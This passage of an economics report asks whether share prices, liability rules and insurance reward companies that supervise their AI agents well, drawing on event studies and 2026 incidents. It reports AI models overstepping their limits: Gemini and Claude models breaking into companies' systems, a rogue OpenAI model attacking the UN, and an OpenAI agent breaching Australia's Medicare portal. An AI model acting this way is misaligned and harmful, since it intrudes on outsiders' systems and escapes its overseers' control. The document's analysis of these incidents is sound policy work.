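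An AI agent that leaks customers' records would therefore probably cost shareholders more than one that shuts down the order system for a day. The loss would also depend on publicity and surprise. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more after severe attacks, attacks covered by prominent media such as CNN and the *Financial Times*, and a company's first attack.

### Event studies of AI failures

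*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the larger of two event studies of AI failures, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more at small companies and in recent years. Failures of accuracy lowered prices the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

The sample of 120 incidents is large enough that the study could detect an average fall of about 0.8%, if returns were as spread out as in the last two rows of the table and the incidents were unrelated. The ranking of the four types is less certain because, with 30 incidents of each, two types would have to differ by about 2.3 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

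The ranking makes sense if shareholders care mainly about revenue, since customers may stop paying for a service that gives wrong answers. But a service can fail because the model is poor, even if the company supervises it well. The study measures the cost of AI failures, only some of which would have come from deficient oversight.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger figure, an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five US companies. For a bank worth $50 billion, that would be a loss of $10.5 billion.

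Ordinary daily fluctuations cannot explain a fall of that size, so something serious must have happened to at least some of the five companies. It is much less clear whether the AI incidents caused it. A bank's shares rarely lose a fifth of their value unless investors fear for its solvency or the whole market is in trouble. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. They present this financial weakness as part of the damage from AI incidents, but it could equally explain the fall in share prices, because struggling companies tend to lose more on any bad news.

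Even if AI incidents caused the whole fall, five companies are too few to predict what would happen to a sixth. If two of them fell by 45% and three by 5%, the average fall would be 21%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from a fall of 48% to a rise of 6%.

The study also reports that other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days. If financial shares as a group typically drift from the market by 0.5% a day, chance alone would produce an average move of about 0.4% across five three-day periods, so the reported loss could be chance. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI incident would cost a bank, and it doesn't measure how investors price weak oversight before one happens.

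### Alphabet and Meta

In 2026, several developers admitted that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Two of them, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, were already publicly traded.

Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May, according to BÖRSE ONLINE, a German financial magazine. In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a database. A testing partner told Google about the incidents in July, but Google made them public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google had seen no need to disclose them because they had caused no damage.

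Alphabet's shares did not fall when Reuters reported security incidents involving Gemini on September 18 (Insider Monkey, *Alphabet (GOOGL) Faces Gemini Security Questions. Could AI Agents Raise its Risks?*, 2026). They were up 3.5% about ten minutes into trading that day (每日经济新闻, *谷歌母公司Alphabet股价上涨3.5%*, 2026). *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction to the disclosure. Alphabet also faced a privacy fine around the same time (*Alphabet profitiert trotz KI-Sicherheitsdebatte*, 2026).

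On September 23, Alphabet's shares fell 3.4%. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) attributes the fall to Meta's new AI assistant and to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends down as oil prices, Treasury yields rise* (2026) reports that the whole US market fell that day as bond yields and oil prices rose.

Moves of this size could easily hide an effect of the Gemini disclosure. If Alphabet's shares typically fluctuate by 1.5% a day for other reasons, a one-day reaction would have to be about 3% to stand out. A fall of 0.46%, the average Weinberger measured for new accounting weaknesses, would be too small to detect, although it would cost shareholders $4.6 billion for every $1 trillion of market value.

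Investors may also have learned little about how Alphabet compares with its rivals, because Google was the fourth developer to report such an incident, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta had blamed a testing partner's misconfigured system. No published report appears to link a move in Meta's shares to its admission.

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so a reaction to its failures can appear only in other companies' share prices. US stocks fell on September 28, the same day as news of the war with Iran and of a rogue OpenAI model attacking the United Nations. Dittman (2026) mentions both in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*. Nobody can tell from one day's index how much of the fall came from each.

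### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after disclosing that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. It set the price at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026), and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

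The incidents were already public when the banks chose the price range, so the banks presumably took them into account. A price above the range shows that demand was stronger than the banks had expected. It doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the incidents, or what they would have paid for the same company with better oversight. A 1% discount for poor oversight would have taken $15 billion off the company's value but only 83 cents off the share price, about a tenth of the width of the range.

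Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The next morning, Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% before the market opened. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in which Taiwan's market lost 6.7% and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank lost 14.5%. Investors were worried about the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive had left, and about new political obstacles to data centres. Apple's plan for its own AI agent was a more direct threat to Anthropic. The article does not give poor oversight as a reason for the fall.

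Anthropic's shares recovered slightly to close at $88.30, according to Phillips (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*. That was 9.1% below the previous day's close, while the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.64%.

An event study cannot reliably estimate the abnormal return in that 9.1% fall, because one earlier day of trading is too little to show how Anthropic's shares normally move with the market. If they normally matched the Nasdaq 100 one for one, the abnormal return was about −4.5%. If they normally moved twice as much as the index, it was slightly above zero, and the market's decline explains the whole fall.

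### News about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release. This nearly amounted to a report of deficient AI oversight before a public failure. In *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), 24/7 Wall St. told investors that models held back for safety reasons earn no revenue.

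The Axios report could also have pleased investors, because a model that is hard to control may be unusually capable. No published account appears to tie a particular move in Anthropic's shares to the report. On November 27, three days after the report, the shares gained 10.98%, their best day since the listing. The Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Any lasting damage from the report was evidently smaller than the effect of other news that week.

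On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

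A rise after a costly safety measure would be expected if shareholders valued oversight. But rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors could have bought shares because they expected a more capable model. They may also have bought because they had feared a delay longer than six weeks. One opening price is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

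### When AI news moves the benchmark

Even a company with a long trading history can be hard to study if news about one AI company affects others. Researchers often compare a share's movement with that of an industry index, assuming that the event they are studying doesn't move the index. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that this assumption may fail for AI. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

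Suppose one developer admits that it can't reliably stop its agents, and its shares fall by 4% as a result. If investors conclude that every developer has the same problem, an index of AI companies might fall by 3%. For a share that normally moves one for one with the index, the study would report an abnormal return of only −1%. If investors instead expect customers to switch to safer rivals, the index might rise by 1%, and the study would report −5% for the same 4% loss.

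A wide market index reduces this problem but is affected by more unrelated news. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis without the affected companies in the index, and looking at price changes within the day. Neither method would show how investors judged the company's oversight before the news.

### The price of a deficiency before a failure

The fall in a share price after a failure is a poor measure of how much investors discount a company for weak oversight. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure would cost a $10 billion company $500 million, and that the chance of one this year is 2% if the company supervises its AI agents well and 10% if it doesn't. Investors who know how well the company supervises its agents would deduct the expected loss from the share price before any failure.

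| | Good oversight | Poor oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure | 2% | 10% |
| Deducted from the company's value beforehand | $10 million | $50 million |
| Further fall if the failure happens | $490 million | $450 million |

The market's discount for poor oversight is the $40 million difference in the second row, or 0.4% of the company's value. An event study would measure only the last row. The poorly supervised company loses less there because its shareholders had already allowed for more of the damage.

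If investors cannot tell which companies have poor oversight, they deduct $30 million from the value of each. A failure then raises their estimate of the chance that a company has poor oversight from 50% to 83%, which adds about $13 million to the expected loss for each later year the risk remains. The failure itself lowers the company's market value by far more, $470 million.

This reasoning fits some of the evidence on cyberattacks. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more at companies with stronger data privacy systems, whose shareholders presumably felt safer. But Kamiya and colleagues found that active risk management by the board reduced the fall. Shareholders may trust such a board to limit the damage and prevent a repeat.

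Florackis and colleagues (2023) and three other teams cited by Maréchal and colleagues found that investors price cyber risk to some extent in the returns of listed companies, even before any breach. Such research compares companies that appear more exposed to cyber risk with others. Higher average returns at the exposed companies point to a higher cost of capital. Lenders also charge a little for cyber risk in advance, and much more after a breach.

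Exposure, however, is different from poor control. A hospital chain with excellent security may still be more exposed than a quarry with none, because it holds millions of patients' records. A similar study could find that heavy users of AI agents have a higher cost of capital without showing that investors distinguish careful users from careless ones.

Security disclosures relate more closely to oversight. According to Maréchal and colleagues' summary, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010) compared 1,641 companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security with 19,266 that did not. The disclosing companies had higher market values and narrower gaps between the buying and selling prices of their shares. Companies with good security have more reason to talk about it, so the disclosures may not have caused these differences.

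No equivalent study for AI appears to exist yet. Searches for 2025 and 2026 research linking companies' AI governance disclosures to their share returns or cost of equity found none that measures oversight directly. AI-related disclosures in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies grew by about 700% between fiscal 2019 and 2024, according to Johannesson and colleagues, so researchers have plenty of text to study. But a company that writes a lot about AI may just use a lot of it, so researchers who counted mentions could credit good oversight for share returns that came from investors' enthusiasm for AI.

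## Harm to outsiders, liability and insurance

Event studies measure what shareholders lose, which can be far less than the total harm. If a retailer's AI agent emails a customer's address to a stranger who then robs her, she bears the loss. The retailer's shareholders lose only what she can recover from the company, plus any sales lost to the bad publicity. Even investors who fully understand a company's AI oversight have no financial reason to value its shares less for harm that will never reduce their returns.

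### How much of the harm reaches investors

Suppose, using invented figures, that poor oversight of its AI agents gives a firm a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. The firm has $2 billion in assets and would bear 20% of the harm, also $2 billion, through lawsuits, fines and lost sales. Its investors therefore expect to lose $20 million a year, so even perfectly informed investors would charge for only a fifth of the risk.

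Limited liability means that investors can lose what they put into the firm but nothing more. Their expected loss is therefore

chance of the incident × the smaller of (share borne × harm) and (the firm's assets)

In this example, the firm runs out of money just as the harm reaches $10 billion, and outsiders bear everything beyond that.

| Harm if the incident happens | Expected loss to society per year | Expected loss to investors per year | Investors' part of the total |
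|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% |

The cap also limits what tougher liability law can achieve. If the firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, investors' expected loss from a $1 billion incident would rise from $2 million to $10 million. The expected loss from a $10 billion incident would stay at $20 million, because the firm would have nothing more to pay with.

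Loans can further reduce what victims can recover. If banks have lent the firm $1 billion against its assets, they collect before the victims, who can reach only the other $1 billion. Kim and colleagues found that banks demand extra collateral from companies with weak controls. That collateral protects the banks partly at the expense of anyone the company later harms.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

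Lawyers call a party judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how such a party behaves. Taking care costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), which would cause a loss L. Society does best when the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × L

A firm that is liable for any harm it causes, but has assets A smaller than L, instead minimises x + p(x) × A, provided it cares only about its average outcome. It takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. It may also take on activities that it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

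Suppose the firm with $2 billion in assets could halve its 1% risk by spending $15 million a year on logs, spending limits and tested off switches. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 million but investors' by only $10 million, so the firm would not buy the safeguards. Even if it were liable for all the harm, it would buy them only if it had more than $3 billion to lose.

A negligence rule works better in this model because a firm that takes due care escapes all liability. If due care includes the safeguards, the firm can spend $15 million on them or face an expected $20 million in liability, so it buys them. Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) revisits his comparison of the two rules with that assumption in mind. The distinction between effort and spending makes no difference in this example, since the safeguards cost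 less than 1% of the firm's assets.

Courts have not settled what due care for AI agents requires. Once they do, an independent examiner's report could help a firm prove that it took due care. In the example, the safeguards still leave a 0.5% chance of an incident each year, so proof of due care would remove an expected loss of $10 million a year.

Accounting failures raise much less of this problem because false accounts mostly mislead investors. Shareholders overpay for their shares, and lenders rely on covenants tied to the wrong figures. Workers and suppliers also suffer if the company collapses, but the people who lose most are the ones who set the company's cost of capital. The effects researchers measured after Sarbanes-Oxley therefore probably overstate what investors would charge for an AI oversight deficiency that mainly endangers outsiders.

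Data breaches are a closer comparison, because customers bear much of the harm. Huang and Wang found that loan terms worsened more after breaches once states required companies to notify the people affected. Lenders can evidently price harm to outsiders when the law makes the company pay for some of it.

### Whether owners, customers and regulators close the gap

Many shareholders own shares across the whole market, so they also lose money when a firm harms other companies. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of every listed company, and half of the $10 billion in harm falls on other listed companies. The firm pays $2 billion in compensation, half of it to those companies. The fund loses $100 million on its shares in the firm and, after compensation, $200 million on its shares in the victims. Its financial incentive to seek better oversight should therefore be three times that of an investor who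 has the same stake in the firm but owns nothing else.

This gives the fund a reason to press managers or vote against directors, but it barely affects the share price. If the fund sells its shares in the firm, its other holdings remain just as exposed. The buyer, who may own nothing else, will deduct only the firm's own expected loss from the price. In Lambert and colleagues' model, a failure that hurts the whole market raises the return investors require only to the extent that the firm's own cash falls at the same time, and limited liability caps that fall. The fund also has no stake in the half of the harm that falls on households and governments.

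Customers can punish a company that hurts them by taking their business elsewhere. An earlier study found that breached banks lost deposits. But outsiders harmed by an AI agent have no business to withdraw, and customers sometimes leave for reasons other than poor oversight. Anthropic lost federal business because it insisted on limits to how its models could be used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic had refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

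Regulators can halt a product, which could cost investors more than any lawsuit. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune. But this risk gives investors a reason to reward good oversight only if officials treat well-supervised companies better. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk over a dispute about permitted uses. In August a district court largely sided with the company and found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. An investor pricing this risk would have had to forecast politics and court rulings more than assess the quality of Anthropic's controls.

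### Who paid for the Medicare breach

A small incident in Australia shows how the costs are divided when an AI agent harms an outsider. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company's internal work, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

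OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached credentials. But its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed medical records.

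Services Australia had to investigate and repair the portal, and analysts worked overnight to confirm the flaw. The government set up a taskforce, commissioned a review and began checking its other computer systems. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. Following that advice would leave potential victims paying for part of the defence.

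OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A hundred days of searching at that rate would cost $50 million, or 0.005% of the value of a trillion-dollar company. OpenAI promised support for the affected agencies and money for cyber defences from a $1 billion global fund. The share of its computing power devoted to alignment rose to a "low double-digit percentage", a far larger commitment than the search.

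Yet most of these costs arose because OpenAI chose to look for incidents and report them. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A developer that had never looked for incidents would probably have incurred none of these costs.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears to have faced no fine or criminal charge over the breach. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that this would be hard because an AI agent cannot legally intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had the necessary intent or knowledge, even though nobody had directed the agent to act as it did.

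Australia plans to change this. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, argues that the market already rewards developers for building capable systems quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

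Such an offence would resemble the negligence rule in Shavell's model, and it would make evidence of good oversight valuable. It might benefit private assurance less, because a government institute would do the planned safety assessments. The White House, by contrast, has advised US agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents.

The breach did little direct damage, so we can't infer from it how investors would react to a costly one. It suggests that a company can cause a small harm without facing any legal costs. The table above shows why the company responsible for a huge harm may pay only part of the cost.

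### AI exclusions in ordinary insurance

Liability insurance could make companies pay each year for the risk they pose to outsiders. Because an insurer would expect to pay for accidents, it has a reason to inspect companies before accidents happen, and it can charge careless ones more.

Until recently, many businesses relied on general liability insurance, the standard cover for injuring other people or damaging their property. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, published a set of forms for excluding generative AI. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third excludes claims over products and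 finished work. The general liability forms have been available since January 2026 (Recamara 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*).

Insurers took up generative AI exclusions quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance, had found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Each record is a regulatory filing rather than a customer's policy, so the count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expected that number to become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

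The broadest exclusion applies if AI contributed to the claim, however well the company supervised it. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim. Checking the estimate would not preserve the cover, so the exclusion gives the contractor no reason to check. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

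Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). These exclusions matter more when an agent's bad advice loses a client money without injuring anyone. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, which leaves room for disputes over cyber and professional claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

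Losing cover can make a company more careful, because its own assets are then at stake. In Shavell's model, if insurers cannot observe how careful firms are, banning insurance would generally lead previously insured firms to take more care. But a company that loses its cover will not respond this way unless it knows about the loss. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view of the cyber-risk specialist Erin Kenneally that most do not know. Victims of a small company without cover would also be less likely to receive full compensation.

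### Premiums that depend on audited controls

Insurance improves care when insurers can cheaply check how much care is taken. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can easily verify, with behaviour such as how well a utility trains its operators. A cap on a refund agent's payments is like a safety device. Whether an employee reads the sample of refunds she approves is a matter of behaviour, which an examiner would have to test over several months.

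If insurers cannot tell good oversight from bad, compulsory insurance could make matters worse, because a fully insured firm whose premium never changes has no financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets even when their activities would be worthwhile.

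Firms with few assets will rarely buy enough insurance voluntarily. For the firm in the first example, insuring the full $10 billion would cost at least $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for harm that its investors would not otherwise bear.

Specialist cover for AI exists, but the market is young. Kenneally said most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. According to Rosanes, no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a replacement for the excluded cover in August 2026. When ISO introduced similar exclusions for cyber risk, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies.

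Kenneally also says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in that figure. If it is roughly right, an insurer that asks about passwords and backups will learn little about whether a company can stop its AI agents.

Some insurers are trying to combine insurance with audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents and audits against its own standard. An insurer that relies on an audit loses money if the audit misses something, so it has a reason to be strict. It is unclear how much, if at all, a good audit result lowers the premium.

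Premium savings would probably cover the full cost of assurance only on a large policy. Suppose a policy pays $100 million after a serious agent incident, and the insurer charges 1.5 times the claims it expects. If the insurer lowers its estimate of the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 0.5% after an examination, the premium falls from $1.5 million to $0.75 million. The saving covers about a third of the $2.3 million that assurance cost in the earlier examples. The policy would have to pay about $307 million for the saving to cover the whole cost.

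An insurer could create stronger demand for independent examinations by refusing to cover AI agents that haven't had one. A company that needs insurance to win customers would then value the examination report at what those customers are worth, rather than at $750,000.

### Why insurers may not cover a catastrophe

According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. One reason is the size of the harm. Another is that many companies use the same few models, so their claims could arrive together.

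Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every customer uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. It would then need about fifty times as much money in reserve and would have to charge customers for holding it.

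Insurers can protect themselves by capping each policy and limiting how many customers depend on one model. Those caps would leave the largest harms uninsured, and those harms also exceed most companies' assets. For such cases, Shavell considers safety regulation and criminal penalties, which do not depend on the firm's ability to pay. But a regulator has to know which precautions to require, and criminal punishment is costly to impose.

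### Rewards for deploying faster

Even a company that would pay for its agents' mistakes may gain more by deploying them early than by waiting. In the previous section's example, poor oversight raised a $10 billion company's yearly chance of a $500 million failure from 2% to 10%. Suppose that company could either deploy its agents now and improve oversight over the next six months, or wait until the controls are ready. The agents would save it $100 million a year.

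Deploying early saves shareholders $50 million but adds $20 million in expected losses from failures, so they come out $30 million ahead. If a failure would also cost outsiders $2 billion, six months of poor oversight would add $80 million to the outsiders' expected losses. Investors would still prefer to deploy early, even though shareholders and outsiders taken together would be worse off.

There is some evidence that the market pushes in this direction. Moody's has warned that slow adopters of AI could pay more for capital, and Chakravorti describes investors as lining up for Anthropic's shares in the hope of enormous returns, despite the warnings in its prospectus. He also notes that Anthropic acknowledges human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity. But Moody's was warning about business prospects, and strong demand for Anthropic's shares doesn't show that investors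 would have paid less for a slower, safer company.

The evidence that investors reward restraint is just as weak. Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed training its next model, but the rise has other plausible explanations. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not meet its safety standards in internal tests, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI was still private, so there was no market price from which to judge investors' reaction.
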